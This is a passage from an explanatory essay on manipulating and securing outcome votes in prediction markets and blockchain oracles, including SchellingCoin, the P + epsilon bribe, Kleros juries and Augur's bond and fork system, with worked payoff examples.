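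The market had 198 traders, who used virtual currency. The best performers in each period became eligible for a raffle with prizes worth up to $150. Students who gave ratings were entered in a draw for a $20 prize, with better odds if they had rated more often, but nothing rewarded honest ratings. Some classes had only three to five raters, and the website showed how many ratings had gone into each payout, so students could estimate how much their own rating would affect it.

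The prices were informative. An average of the last four days' prices explained 58% of the variation in the next rating, while the previous rating explained 48%. Much of the new information came from students in the class. Chakraborty and colleagues found that when the price lay between the previous and next ratings, these students traded toward the next rating 53.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for everyone else.

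They defined manipulation as giving an insincere rating to make money in the market. They could not observe beliefs, so they looked for groups of students who gave a class the same rating and each made at least 1,000 units of currency trading its shares. The group that stood out was three students who sold shares in a class, rated it low and made about 9,000 units between them. They supplied a fifth of the ratings, and the payout was the lowest that class ever had. Some pairs made smaller profits in other markets, but it was unclear whether they had meant to manipulate anything.

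This test cannot separate liars from honest critics, because three students who really disliked a class would also have sold its shares and rated it low. The test also misses anyone who rated dishonestly but lost money.

As a second check, the head of the computer science department compared the ratings with the university's official evaluations for seven classes. The correlation was 0.86, which suggests that students mostly rated honestly. But with only seven classes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.98, and averaging the ratings over three periods would hide manipulation in a single period.

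The markets do show that people with an opportunity to manipulate often don't take it, or at least don't profit from it. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that students may not have noticed the opportunity, or may have cared more about giving accurate feedback than about winning a prize. Many raters also resembled the absent Bob, since only 33 people traded in the final period while at least 70 gave ratings. These results are little evidence of how voters would behave with $50,000 at stake.

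### How far the model reaches

Alice and Bob can both profit because the sponsor pays them. In a market where traders create shares in pairs, their winnings would have to come from other traders, who might stay away if they knew the voters were betting. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) gives an earlier model in which people who can influence an outcome bet against each other. Employees bet on whether a project will finish on time, and they can also help it along or hold it back. Part of the effort on each side is wasted because optimists try to help the project while pessimists try to delay it.

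The same effort changes the odds more for someone whose estimate is close to 50%, so that person pushes harder and the two sides do not cancel exactly. Having bettors on both sides of a vote therefore does not ensure a fair result, though it should be less harmful than having both on the same side.

Another approach is to choose a scoring rule that does not reward harmful actions. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, identify every rule of a standard type with this property, and show that with *n* participants the organizer may have to pay roughly *n* times as much. Chakraborty points out that the method also requires knowing which outcomes the organizer prefers. That suits a company that wants its product released on time, but is of little use for settling a dispute, where the organizer wants the true answer, whichever it is.

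The model also leaves out pay for honest voting. Suppose Bob is certain to trade under the quadratic rule, *q*₀ is still 0.25, and the organizer could see each voter's evidence and pay a bonus for voting with it. A $1 bonus would change little, because Alice could keep Bob's vote by stopping at 74 cents instead of 75. She would do better by letting him vote honestly only if the bonus exceeded about $8.33 per voter. An organizer who can afford a $25 subsidy could afford that, but no organizer can see the evidence. For larger groups, Chakraborty proposes limiting each trader's budget and paying voters through peer prediction.

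The model also has no deposits, and the usual kind would make matters worse. Suppose both voters lose $10 whenever their votes differ. Alice can now move the price to 85 cents and still keep Bob's vote, because he earns $2.25 whether he agrees with her or disagrees and pays the fine. Her share of the $25 rises from 75% to 91%, and Bob has even less reason to vote for what he believes.

Adding voters who are honest and don't trade helps somewhat, because Alice and Bob no longer control the whole payout. Chakraborty and Das describe a case in which Alice's price is still uninformative when Bob is likely to trade, but Bob now consults his own evidence before deciding whether to join her, so his trade reveals what he knows. Adding traders may not help in the same way. In Chakraborty's simulations, ten other people traded between Alice and Bob, and both still made at least as much from the two-person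 game's strategies as when either of them was truthful.

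## Paying voters for agreeing with the majority: SchellingCoin and Kleros

Alice and Bob earn nothing for voting honestly, because no organizer can see what evidence they received. But an organizer can pay each voter for matching the others, since it sees how everyone voted.

### Truth as the easiest answer to agree on

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate can often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) gives the example of two prisoners in separate rooms who go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight. One of the numbers is 100,000 and the others look like 14,237 or 81,259, so most people pick 100,000 and expect the other prisoner to do the same. Buterin argues that the truth stands out in the same way, because voters who cannot confer have no easy way to agree on a particular lie.

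SchellingCoin was his design for reporting facts such as the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, to programs on a blockchain. Each voter submits a scrambled version of her answer, which hides it and prevents her from changing it, and then reveals the answer in the next round. The system sorts the answers and pays everyone whose answer falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

For a yes/no question, this amounts to paying a fixed reward *P* to everyone who votes with the majority. (This *P* is a sum of money, not the probability *p* in *pn* > *L*.) Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, gives the payoffs:

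| | You vote for the true answer | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Others vote for the true answer | *P* | 0 |
| Others vote for the false answer | 0 | *P* |

Like a fine for minority votes, this reward favours the truth only while voters expect it to win.

Bets can shift that expectation. Suppose ether trades at $2,000 and most voters hold contracts that pay more if the reported price is higher. Each could report $2,002, which is probably still in the paid range and pulls the median up slightly. Voters who foresee this must raise their answers to stay in the range. Buterin calls this "micro-cheating" and suggests rounding prices to two significant digits, or naming an exact exchange and time, so that nearly everyone gives the same answer. He also suggests recruiting voters whose interests conflict.

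### Weighting voters by past agreement

In *Truthcoin* (2015), Paul Sztorc proposed a blockchain for prediction markets in which holders of a special voting coin would decide the outcomes. Rahman and colleagues classify it as a reputation-based vote with slashing. Voters answer a batch of questions, and the system compares each voter's answers with the pattern that has the most support. Reputation then moves from voters who depart from that pattern to those who match it.

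Earlier reputation still counts, so a voter's weight changes gradually. Suppose the latest batch counts for a fifth. A voter with 10% of all reputation, whose answers in this batch would have earned her only 5%, drops to 9%. A voter whose lie fails therefore loses some influence over later votes and some of the income from them. If the lie wins, the honest voters lose reputation instead.

Truthcoin also keeps votes anonymous, which makes it hard to organize a group of liars. Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points* explains what Sztorc calls the "double-agent incentive". The reward for being in the majority is largest when the majority is narrow, so an honest voter gains by promising to lie with the group, then voting for the truth while the others lie. The organizers can therefore never be sure how many of their supporters will vote as promised.

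### A bribe that is never paid

Buterin had considered bribery in 2014. In his example, someone with 1% of the votes announces a false answer and promises a tiny bonus to anyone who votes for it. In theory this makes the false answer more attractive than the truth, but he thought the idea absurd in practice, because voters would still expect each other to tell the truth.

In January 2015, the computer scientist Andrew Miller devised a bribe that works even on voters who are certain the truth will win. The briber promises to pay everyone who votes for the false answer *P* plus a small amount, epsilon (*ε*), but only if the false answer loses.

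Suppose there are 101 voters, the system pays $10 for voting with the majority, and *ε* is $1. A voter can reason as follows:

1. If most of the others vote truthfully, the truth wins. She gets $10 from the system for telling the truth or $11 from the briber for lying.
2. If most of the others lie, the false answer wins. She gets nothing for telling the truth or $10 from the system for lying.
3. If the others split 50–50, her vote decides the outcome and she gets $10 either way.

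Lying is never worse and usually better, whatever she believes about the others. If everyone reasons this way, all 101 voters lie and the false answer wins. The briber's condition is not met, so he pays nothing, and the system pays each liar $10.

Voters have to believe that the briber would pay if the lie failed. Buterin suggests that the briber could lock the money in a contract on the blockchain, leave it with a trusted third party, or rely on his reputation. At most 50 voters can lie and still lose, so he needs $550 to cover payments of $11 each. If he has also spent $1,000 on 50,000 shares in the false answer at 2 cents each and the lie wins, he receives $50,000 and gets his $550 back.

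The argument assumes that voters care only about money. Buterin points out that Bitcoin has the same weakness. In 2015, the computers that maintain its ledger earned 25 bitcoins for adding a block to the winning version, so a briber could have promised 25.01 to any that backed a fraudulent version and lost. Bitcoin had still survived. He thought there might be enough altruism to make attackers doubt they would succeed, and that voting schemes might work in practice for the same reason.

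### Deposits, counter-bribes and forks

To counter this, Sztorc proposed requiring a large deposit and taking more of it from the minority the closer the vote is, up to all of it at nearly 50–50. If each of the 101 voters deposits $1,000, the briber has to promise at least $1,011 to each liar who might lose a close vote, and he needs about $50,500 in reserve instead of $550. This keeps out bribers without much capital, but a successful bribe is no more expensive because the briber still pays nothing if the lie wins.

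Buterin compares this with letting each round of voting decide who was right in the previous one. A briber would then have to corrupt every later round as well, but money paid in later rounds is worth less today. At an interest rate of 1% a round, an endless series of $10 rewards is worth $1,000, so a $1,000 deposit gives about the same protection more simply. The chain of rounds can also fail if voters expect a briber to buy one distant round, because they then have a reason to cooperate with him in all the rounds before it.

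Voters could also try to take the briber's money. If exactly 51 of the 101 tell the truth and 50 lie, the truthful answer wins and the briber owes the liars $550. But with 52 truthful voters, any one of them could lie instead and earn $11 rather than $10 without changing the result. Buterin considers having everyone vote truthfully with a probability of, for example, 60%, but then each voter would do better by always lying.

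Someone who holds shares in the true answer might offer a counter-bribe, promising truthful voters an extra $2 if the truth wins and $11 if it loses. Telling the truth then pays $12 instead of $11 when the others are truthful, and $11 instead of $10 when they lie. This works, but she has to pay 101 voters $2 each, while the briber pays nothing, because he owes money only to voters who lie and lose. If he raises his offer to $14, she has to raise hers again.

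In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) argues that all these difficulties arise because a voting system cannot tell whether 20% of voters were bribed to oppose a true answer or 80% were bribed to support a false one. Users often can, so he proposes letting them choose between the answers. Anyone who thinks a vote went wrong can "raise the alarm" by depositing 50 times the normal reward, which splits the system into two versions, one for each answer. Each version has its own currency and rewards the people who voted for its answer.

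With a $10 reward, someone who votes against the majority and raises the alarm gains $550 on the version with the true answer if the majority lied, but loses $600 if it was honest. If users reliably abandon the false version, voters have a reason to tell the truth even when they expect the others to lie. Programs that cannot check the answer could follow whichever version's currency has the higher price. An attacker would then have to keep buying a currency that will be nearly worthless once he stops. The prediction market Augur later built its own form of fork.

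### Buying votes in secret

Hiding votes should make bribery harder, because the buyer cannot check how a voter voted unless she chooses to prove it. *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) lists several ways she could. She can give the buyer the random number that unlocks her scrambled vote, supply a cryptographic proof of what it contains, or sign a contract that destroys some of her money if she votes differently than she promised. Even if a system could prevent all of this during the vote, its payments would reveal how she voted afterwards, as they would in any design that pays people for voting with the majority.

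Honest users who see a public bribe know they may need to respond. In 2018, Philip Daian and colleagues described how a buyer could hide the extent of the bribery with what they called a "dark DAO". Voters hand control of their votes to a program running on secure hardware. The program casts the votes as the buyer wants, pays the voters, and does not disclose how many have joined. Outsiders may know about the offer but not whether it has attracted 2% of the votes or 60%, which makes it harder to decide whether a surprising result calls for a fork.

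A buyer may be able to gain influence by paying people to leave instead of paying them to lie. *Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts* (2025) analyzes contracts that pay some of Ethereum's validators to leave. Validators put up deposits to help maintain Ethereum's ledger, so when some withdraw, an attacker's share of the deposits rises without his adding to his own. Someone with 10% of the deposits would have about 18% if half of the other deposits were withdrawn. The same method could work on a group of voters.

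### How Kleros chooses and pays its jurors

Kleros picks jurors by lot and pays them for agreeing with the majority. Its founders hoped it would handle disputes too small for a lawyer, such as one over a few hundred dollars' worth of web design. People who want to serve deposit a token called PNK in a court for a particular subject. When a dispute reaches that court, a lottery fills the seats on the jury, and each person's chance of getting a seat is proportional to their deposit. One person can fill several seats and cast several votes.

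Jurors can vote in secret using the same two steps as SchellingCoin, although low-stakes courts may use public votes for convenience. A juror whose vote differs from the final ruling loses a fixed part of the minimum deposit for each seat she holds. With a $200 minimum and a 10% rate, she loses $20 a seat. The jurors who voted for the ruling divide the fines and the fees for their round.

Either side can appeal, and each new jury has one more than twice as many seats as the last, so the sizes run 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. The last appeal determines which jurors were right in every earlier round. This changes the incentive to follow a dishonest majority, because a later jury may overturn its decision.

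Suppose three jurors are each due a $10 fee and risk a $20 fine, and one of them expects the other two to lie. If she joins them, she gains $10 if the ruling stands and loses $20 if an appeal reverses it. If she tells the truth, she loses $20 if the ruling stands, but a reversal gives her all $30 in fees and the other two jurors' fines, a total of $70. She does better by telling the truth if she thinks the chance of a reversal is more than one in four. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. It also makes bribery more expensive, because a briber would have to offer more than $90 to buy the vote of a juror who is sure of a reversal.

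Someone still has to pay for the appeal. At $10 a juror, going from three jurors to 31 costs $530 in fees. In one version of the rules, both sides have to put up money, and if only one does, it wins without another vote. A wealthy bettor could therefore win because nobody on the other side paid. Lesaege and colleagues try to prevent this by letting outsiders fund either side and rewarding the winning side's funders with an extra stake taken from the losing side. This works best when the right answer is obvious, because then outsiders can expect to make money by defending it.

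Many disputes reach Kleros through Reality.eth, a question-and-answer system that tries to settle them with bonds first. Someone posts an answer with a bond, and anyone who disagrees can replace it by posting a different answer with a bond at least twice as large. If nobody does so within a set time, the last answer stands and those who gave it collect the bonds behind the other answers. Starting at $10, ten doublings bring the bond to $10,240, so defending any answer soon becomes expensive, and a true answer could lose to someone with more money. Until the answer is final, someone can pay a fee to send the question to an arbitrator such as Kleros, whose ruling replaces the bidding. The prediction market Omen, launched in 2020, used this arrangement.

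### The chance of judging one's own bet

If traders could volunteer to judge a dispute, those with large positions would be among the first to do so. Choosing jurors by lottery after the dispute arises makes it much less likely that any particular one of them will serve.

Suppose a bettor has deposited $1,000 in a court where other people have deposited $99,000. She has 1% of the total and about a 3% chance of getting at least one of three seats. But she can improve her chances by depositing more before the draw:

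| Her deposit | Share of all deposits | At least one of 3 seats | Majority of 3 seats | Majority of 31 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 3% | 0.03% | Almost 0 |
| $11,000 | 10% | 27% | 3% | Almost 0 |
| $42,400 | 30% | 66% | 22% | 1% |
| $99,000 | 50% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| $148,500 | 60% | 94% | 65% | 87% |

Appeals hurt her chances if she holds less than half of the deposits, because a larger jury is more likely to reflect the whole pool. With more than half, she can keep appealing until she wins. She also gets her deposit back after the case, minus any fines, although buying that many tokens would push up their price and a scandal might make them hard to sell.

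The lottery gives less protection against a bettor who has already been chosen as a juror. Suppose the bettor with a $1,000 deposit holds 10,000 shares in the false answer, and other jurors each have a four-in-five chance of telling the truth. Before the draw, her chance of deciding the case is about 1%, so the prospect of lying is worth a little under $100. If she gets one seat, her vote decides the case when the other two jurors split, which happens 32% of the time, so a false vote is worth an expected $3,200 to her. With the same $10 fees and $20 fines, a false vote would cost her only about $18 in expected fines and lost pay if nobody appealed, so the deterrent has to come from the appeal.

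Specialized courts attract jurors with relevant skills, but fewer people deposit money in them, so a majority is cheaper to buy. Kleros moves repeated appeals to broader courts with larger deposits, whose jurors may know less about the subject. Lesaege and colleagues also planned courts that admit only people on a register of verified humans and limit each to one vote. A bettor would then need accomplices to control a jury, no matter how much she deposited.

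### Doges on Trial

Kleros tested its system in 2018 with a list of pictures of "doge", the Shiba Inu dog from an internet meme. Anyone could submit or challenge a picture, and jurors decided the disputes. By October 23, users had submitted 1,035 images and disputed 135 of them, according to Kleros' *Doges on Trial*. Jurors had cast 905 votes and earned 0.01 ether for each. Of 189 rounds of voting, 155 were unanimous.

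Only 49 addresses ever deposited tokens to become jurors, and after the first three sessions the largest depositor typically held 26% of the total. A person with that share has a 60% chance of getting at least one of three seats and a 17% chance of getting a majority.

Kleros invited people to cheat by offering 2 ether and a collectible digital cat to anyone who got a picture of a cat onto the list. It later raised the reward to 50 ether, according to LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge*. One user, Tristan Roberts, submitted a cat picture and offered jurors 0.3 ether to accept it, 30 times their pay for a vote. He gave up and told CoinDesk (2018) that the bribes would have cost more than the prize.

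The arithmetic supports this. Buying two of three jurors at 0.3 ether each costs 0.6 ether, and buying four of seven on appeal brings the total to 1.8, just under the 2-ether prize. A second appeal, with eight of 15 jurors to buy, raises it to 4.2. But Roberts failed partly because the prize was small. With a 50-ether prize, bribes at the same rate would have cost less than the prize even after appeals to a jury of 127, assuming that jurors accepted them and there were enough jurors to fill the seats. CoinDesk reported that at least one cat seems to have reached the list.

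Some attackers also tried P + epsilon bribes. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* reports that the pilot showed "a fair amount of resistance" to them. This is evidence that jurors do not always take a bribe that they should accept in theory. The result may not hold in large markets, where a briber can offer far more than a few dollars and the jurors may have bets of their own.

The pilot also tested whether jurors would do the work. About 70% of votes were for "not doge", so a lazy juror might have voted that way every time. Kleros estimated that she would have lost about 49 more deposits than she gained. Each wrong vote would have cost her a deposit, and most correct votes would have earned her no extra tokens because unanimous cases had no fines to collect.

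Votes were public, so late voters could have copied earlier ones. In 26 divided rounds, jurors cast 11 losing votes after the majority was settled, compared with about 13 expected if voting order were random. The difference could easily be chance. Copying might have been a poor strategy, because an appeal could overturn the majority.

Some of the more revealing cases involved pictures that were not obviously dogs or cats. Someone submitted a portrait of Leonardo Loredan, who ruled Venice under the title "Doge." Kleros notes that a juror who knew about the title might still have voted against the portrait because she expected the others not to know. The payment rule encourages her to ignore what she knows unless she can count on other jurors to learn it too. Adding an explanation to the picture seemed to help.

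Jurors also ruled on 11 pictures that showed both a Shiba Inu and a cat. A picture only had to contain a doge to qualify, so all 11 arguably belonged on the list. Jurors accepted two early ones and rejected the other nine, becoming steadily less willing to accept such pictures. Kleros describes this as a sort of precedent. It made later rulings easier to predict, but jurors were coordinating more on earlier decisions than on the wording of the question.

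### When more money is at stake

Kleros is now used for much more than pictures of dogs. Rahman and colleagues write that voting systems such as Kleros and UMA have settled billions of dollars. This total shows that people are willing to use these systems, but not how often the rulings were right or whether the jurors had bet on the outcomes.

An insurance dispute shows how a juror's outside stake could affect a vote. People who put money into an insurance pool gain when the pool rejects a claim, much as holders of No shares gain when a market settles on No. In *The Kleros experiment has failed*, the blogger deepfivalue alleges that accounts linked to a Kleros founder had hundreds of ether in such a pool and voted to reject claims against it, and that they had more than half of the votes in several rounds. The allegation depends on tracing blockchain addresses to a person, and the blogger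 was involved in one of the cases and admits to being biased. The jury eventually accepted one of the disputed claims after one of the accounts changed its vote.

The rules described in the 2021 paper do not stop someone with money in a pool from judging claims against it. They do not require any check for outside stakes, and a juror with most of the deposits has little reason to fear a fine for disagreeing with the majority. The blogger acknowledges that users could in theory fork Kleros to exclude such voters, but doubts that they would.

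## Augur: escalating bonds and a split of the currency

Any dispute on Augur, a prediction market on Ethereum, ends in a fork if it goes on long enough, whereas a fork is only a remote possibility on Kleros. In a fork, Augur's currency splits into one version for each possible answer, and holders have to choose between them.

Augur raised about $5.5 million in 2015 by selling a token called Reputation, or REP, and opened in July 2018. REP was then worth $377.3 million in total, according to Fortune (2018), or about $34 a token. The developers first described the project in *Augur* (2015), which they revised until November 2020. Early Augur closely resembled Truthcoin, as Rahman and colleagues point out, and whoever created a market took some of the financial risk of running it. A white paper by Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2019), also titled *Augur*, describes the second version, in which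 traders create the shares themselves and most disputes should end when one side refuses to put up a larger bond.

### From the first report to the third bond

Anyone can create an Augur market by naming a source for the answer and a reporter, who may be the creator, and putting up two bonds. The creator loses one bond if the question turns out to be invalid, and the other if the reporter misses a 24-hour deadline or gives an answer that is later overturned. If the reporter misses the deadline, anyone else can report, with the creator's lost bond as the stake.

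The reported answer becomes final unless someone disputes it, within a day at first and within a week in later rounds. Anyone who owns REP can report or dispute, including people with shares in the market. A dispute succeeds if its supporters, who can pool their tokens, fill a bond of

*B* = 2*A* − 3*S*,

where *A* is all the REP staked on the market so far and *S* is the part already on the challengers' answer. Their answer then becomes the one to beat.

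Suppose the true answer is Yes, but the first reporter has bet on No and stakes 100 REP on it.

| Step | Bond | Total on Yes | Total on No |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report: No | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Round 1: Yes challenges | 2 × 100 − 3 × 0 = 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Round 2: No challenges | 2 × 300 − 3 × 100 = 300 | 200 | 400 |
| Round 3: Yes challenges | 2 × 600 − 3 × 200 = 600 | 800 | 400 |

If nobody challenges again, the market settles on Yes and the No side loses its 400 REP. Augur destroys a fifth of that and divides the other 320 among the people who staked 800 on Yes, a return of 40%. Whoever put up the 200 REP in round 1 gets it back with 80 more.

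The winners' return is always 40%. A filled bond brings the challengers' total stake to *S* + (2*A* − 3*S*) = 2(*A* − *S*), which is twice the stake on all the other answers. The winners share 80% of the stake on those answers, which equals 40% of their own.

From round 3 on, the bond at least doubles each time. In this example the twelfth bond would be 307,200 REP, more than 2.5% of the 11 million tokens in existence, and filling a bond that large starts a fork. Even from the minimum first stake of 0.35 REP, a dispute can last at most 20 rounds. Once a bond passes 0.02% of all REP, the next round begins only with a new weekly window, so that honest holders have time to raise the money.

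The 40% return gives people little reason to check small markets. Disputing a minimum first report earns 0.28 REP, which was worth about $10 in July 2018 but only 23 cents at the price of 82 cents a token that Sanders (2026) gives in *Augur (REP) 1-Day Volume Hits $707.33*. Bettors on the true answer have a stronger reason to dispute a false report, since someone with 10,000 Yes shares loses $10,000 if it stands. But they need REP to dispute it, and only $707 worth was traded on the day Sanders describes. The fifth bond in the example would be 2,400 REP, or nearly three days' trading at that volume.

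### What happens in a fork

A fork on a yes/no question creates three new versions of Augur, called universes, for the answers Yes, No and Invalid. Holders have up to 60 days to move their REP into one of them, but REP staked on one of the answers can go only to the matching universe. Tokens cannot be moved again, and any still in the old universe when the period ends stay there permanently. By contrast, when a blockchain such as Ethereum splits, a holder owns coins on both sides.

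The universe that attracts the most REP wins, and the disputed market pays out according to that universe's answer. All other unsettled markets are on hold until then, after which they move to the winning universe.

A fork is still a token-weighted vote, and a false outcome can win. But Peterson and colleagues expect people to stop trading in any universe whose reporters have lied. REP earns its holders a share of trading fees, so without traders it should be worth nothing in that universe. Liars should therefore be penalized even if they win the vote, which a fine for minority votes would not achieve.

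If that is right, a holder who moves 1,000 REP to the false universe loses all of its value whatever the others do. At the 2018 price she loses about $34,000, far more than she could make from 10,000 shares in the false answer. At 82 cents per REP she loses only $820, and lying pays if her tokens have more than an 8% chance of deciding the fork. A thousand tokens out of 11 million will almost never decide it, so the danger comes from large holders and organized groups. The P + epsilon bribe also stops being free, because liars who win still lose their tokens' value and the briber would have to compensate them.

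The developers hope forks will be rare. If people expect a fork to settle on the true outcome, they can expect a 40% return for disputing a lie, and a liar can expect to lose her stake, so disputes should be settled without a fork.

### How much REP has to be worth

An attacker who wins a fork and controls most of the REP in the false universe can settle all the markets that move there, not just the disputed one. The most she could take is the open interest of every unsettled market on Augur, *I*, plus whatever she has bet elsewhere on the same answers. Nobody knows which outside bets are hers, so the white paper counts all those that depend on Augur's rulings, as *J* or its equivalent.

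Let *V* be the total value of REP before the fork, *h* the fraction of tokens that go to the true universe, and *f* the fraction of its old price that REP keeps in the false one. To win, the attacker must move slightly more than *hV* dollars' worth of tokens to the false universe, where they lose 1 − *f* of their value. The attack therefore costs at least (1 − *f*)*hV*, and it doesn't pay as long as

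(1 − *f*)*hV* > *I* + *J*.

If *h* is above one half, the attack fails at any price, because there aren't enough other tokens to outvote the honest ones.

Peterson and colleagues assume that REP in the false universe is worthless (*f* = 0), that at least half of all tokens go to the true universe (*h* ≥ 0.5), and that outside bets are at most half as large as those on Augur (*J* ≤ 0.5*I*). Under these assumptions, REP must be worth more than three times Augur's open interest. For example, with $10 million of open interest, an attacker could win up to $15 million and would have to sacrifice half of all REP, so REP's total value must exceed $30 million.

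The multiple is sensitive to the assumptions:

| REP moved to the true universe (*h*) | Value kept in the false one (*f*) | Outside bets compared with Augur's | REP must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Half | 3 times open interest |
| 30% | 0 | Half | 5 times |
| 50% | 40% | Half | 5 times |
| 30% | 40% | Half | 8.3 times |
| 50% | 0 | Four times | 10 times |

Augur aims for REP to be worth five times open interest and adjusts its reporting fee every week to reach that target. The fee starts at 1% and is capped at 33.3%. If REP is worth half its target, the fee doubles, for example from 1% to 2%. Higher fees should make REP more valuable and discourage new bets. The adjustment may come too late when a big sporting event draws a lot of money in a few days, which is one reason to aim for five times open interest rather than three. Starting from five, open interest can rise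 by two thirds before the ratio falls to three.

Sanders reports a value of $9.04 million for all REP in June 2026. That would protect about $3 million of open interest at the minimum ratio and $1.8 million at the target.

### Bets that Augur cannot see

The developers call the outside bets in *J* parasitic interest. Suppose another website copies Augur's question on an election and pays out on whatever Augur declares. It has no reporters to pay, so it can charge less than Augur. An attacker can buy shares in the false answer there too, so the site adds to what she can win but contributes nothing to the fees that give REP its value. If it also takes customers from Augur, REP becomes cheaper to attack.

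Augur can measure its own open interest exactly, but private bets can be any size, so Peterson and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain the condition holds. They say that every public oracle has this problem, including those run by a company, and that as of 2019 they had seen no significant parasitic interest in Augur.

The fee adjustment could make the problem worse. When open interest grows too large relative to the value of REP, Augur raises its fees, which makes the cheaper copy more attractive. Traders who leave reduce the open interest that Augur measures, so the ratio appears to improve even if they are still betting on Augur's answers elsewhere.

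### Markets written to be invalid

Reporters are supposed to answer Invalid when a question is ambiguous or subjective, or when nobody can know the answer in time. Augur originally paid every outcome of an Invalid market equally, which meant 50 cents a share in a yes/no market.

This rewarded people for writing bad questions. A creator could ask something with an obvious answer but set the deadline a day before anyone could know it. Traders who overlooked the date might sell her 10,000 No shares at 5 cents each, for a total of $500. The scheme needs no false votes, because reporters would be correct to rule the question invalid. She would then collect $5,000 and lose only her bond, which starts at 0.01 ether in the white paper.

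The second version made Invalid an outcome that people can buy. *Augur v2 introduces new features* (The Block, 2019) reports the developers' explanation that if buyers regularly offer more than 20 cents for Invalid, the market probably has a greater than 20% chance of being invalid, and cautious traders should stay away. The article concludes that malicious users can no longer profit from invalid markets. That seems too strong, because someone who writes a trick question can still buy Invalid shares before anyone else spots the flaw. But they now have to compete with other people looking for flaws, and their buying may alert others to the trick.

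Some unclear questions are honest mistakes. Traders in one large Augur market bet on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats won in November, but the outgoing Republican majority kept control until the new members took their seats in January. If the dispute had lasted long enough to force a fork, it might have caused the kind of split that *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* describes, between people who follow the letter of a question and people who follow its spirit.

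### Little trading, and a fork for practice

Augur never forked during the short time its markets were busy. Omelchenko, in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support*, attributes their decline to unreliable software, slow synchronization with the blockchain and Ethereum's high transaction fees. By October 2025, Augur had no active markets, and REP had lost more than 99% of its peak price.

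The Lituus Foundation began reviving the project in March 2025. That June Micah Zoltu, one of the white paper's authors, asked holders to give up REP so that he could force a fork by backing a false answer through all the dispute rounds. By October he had 200,000 REP. He wanted to see the mechanism work in practice, which had never happened because attacking Augur is generally unprofitable. He also wanted to remove holders who no longer followed the project. The foundation supported the idea of a test but said it would not take part.

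Augur's *Phase 1* describes the resulting dispute as an eight-week contest between REP holders and an attacker. Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed*, a calendar of cryptocurrency events, listed June 4, 2026 as the fork's date. The developers named it the Moon Fork because the disputed market concerned NASA's Artemis II moon mission. Holders were still choosing their universe when The Defiant published *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*.

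This fork can measure how many holders notice and move their tokens, which is the *h* in the security condition. But it gives people little incentive to lie, even though that article, a syndicated piece, presents it as a test under real economic pressure. Zoltu chose a time with no active markets to avoid disturbing users, which also left little for an attacker to win, and the people who funded the false side expected to lose their money.

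At 82 cents each, 200,000 REP is worth about $164,000. Someone willing to lose that much could stop every market on Augur from settling for up to two months, even if they didn't expect to win the fork. If REP returned to its 2018 price, the same delay would cost nearly $7 million.

### Would the false version be worthless?

Holders first have to notice the fork. Peterson and colleagues expect nearly all of them to move their REP, because they lose it otherwise. Augur also pays holders a share of each week's fees for checking in, even if there is nothing to report, but without trading there are no fees. Zoltu's campaign to filter out inactive holders suggests that the developers no longer think the threat of losing tokens is enough to keep people watching. Zoltu argues that REP was never meant for passive investors, and that a fork leaves it with people who are paying attention. This may help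 with the next fork, but in the first one an attacker benefits from everyone who has forgotten about their tokens.

Traders then have to care enough to leave the false universe. This is plausible after a famous election, where everyone can see that the ruling was false. It is less plausible for an obscure market that few people followed, especially if the false outcome wins the fork, because all of Augur's other open markets then move to the false universe along with their traders' money. Some of those traders may prefer to stay and hope for honest rulings on their own bets.

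The white paper is not quite consistent about which tokens lose their value. In one place it states that tokens in the false universe do, whichever side wins. In another, it warns holders that they may lose everything by moving to any universe "other than the consensus universe". A holder who takes the warning seriously will wait to see where exchanges and other holders are going, and may follow them to the false universe. She then has the same incentive as the voters in Buterin's payoff table, to vote for the answer she expects to win.

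Ambiguity is the hardest case, because both versions of REP may keep some value. Peterson and colleagues cite a 2006 market on the betting site TradeSports about whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. It did, and news media around the world reported it, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which had not given it. TradeSports ruled that the conditions had not been met. The developers admit that on Augur, holders might split between the two readings and REP might stay valuable in more than one universe.

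If REP in the universe an attacker prefers keeps 40% of its price, the table above shows that Augur's target of five times open interest leaves no margin. The problem may arise even without an attacker, because a holder with a large bet can choose the reading that pays her, as the voter with Carlsen shares did, and keep much of the value of her tokens. The developers say reporters should rule such questions invalid. That works if reporters agree that the question is unclear, but people who care about the letter of a contract may think the TradeSports wording was clear.

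The foundation's new design, Augur Lituus, is meant to make attacks more expensive. After a fork, it would create new REP to replace the tokens that went elsewhere and auction it, so an attacker would have to buy a majority twice. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* reports the foundation's estimate that an attack would cost about 134% of the total value of REP, compared with 92% under the old design. Both figures are well above the 50% that Peterson and colleagues were willing to rely on. Having to buy a majority twice would deter someone trying to pass off an obvious lie, but it would be a much weaker safeguard when honest holders disagree about what the question meant, since each side may be happy to buy more of its own version of the token.

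## Paying voters from trading fees: the Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock mechanism

Augur relies on liars losing money when their tokens fall in value. Freeman and colleagues proposed paying voters directly from a trading fee, and calculated how large the fee must be for an honest vote to earn more than a false one. Their mechanism extends the Alice and Bob model to any number of traders, only some of whom vote.

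Traders deal with an automated market maker, as Alice and Bob did. When trading closes, the organizer asks a small group of voters, whose identities it has checked, whether the event happened. They answer without seeing each other's answers. The organizer then pays each voter according to how her answer compares with that of one other voter, chosen at random.

### Paying more for unexpected agreement

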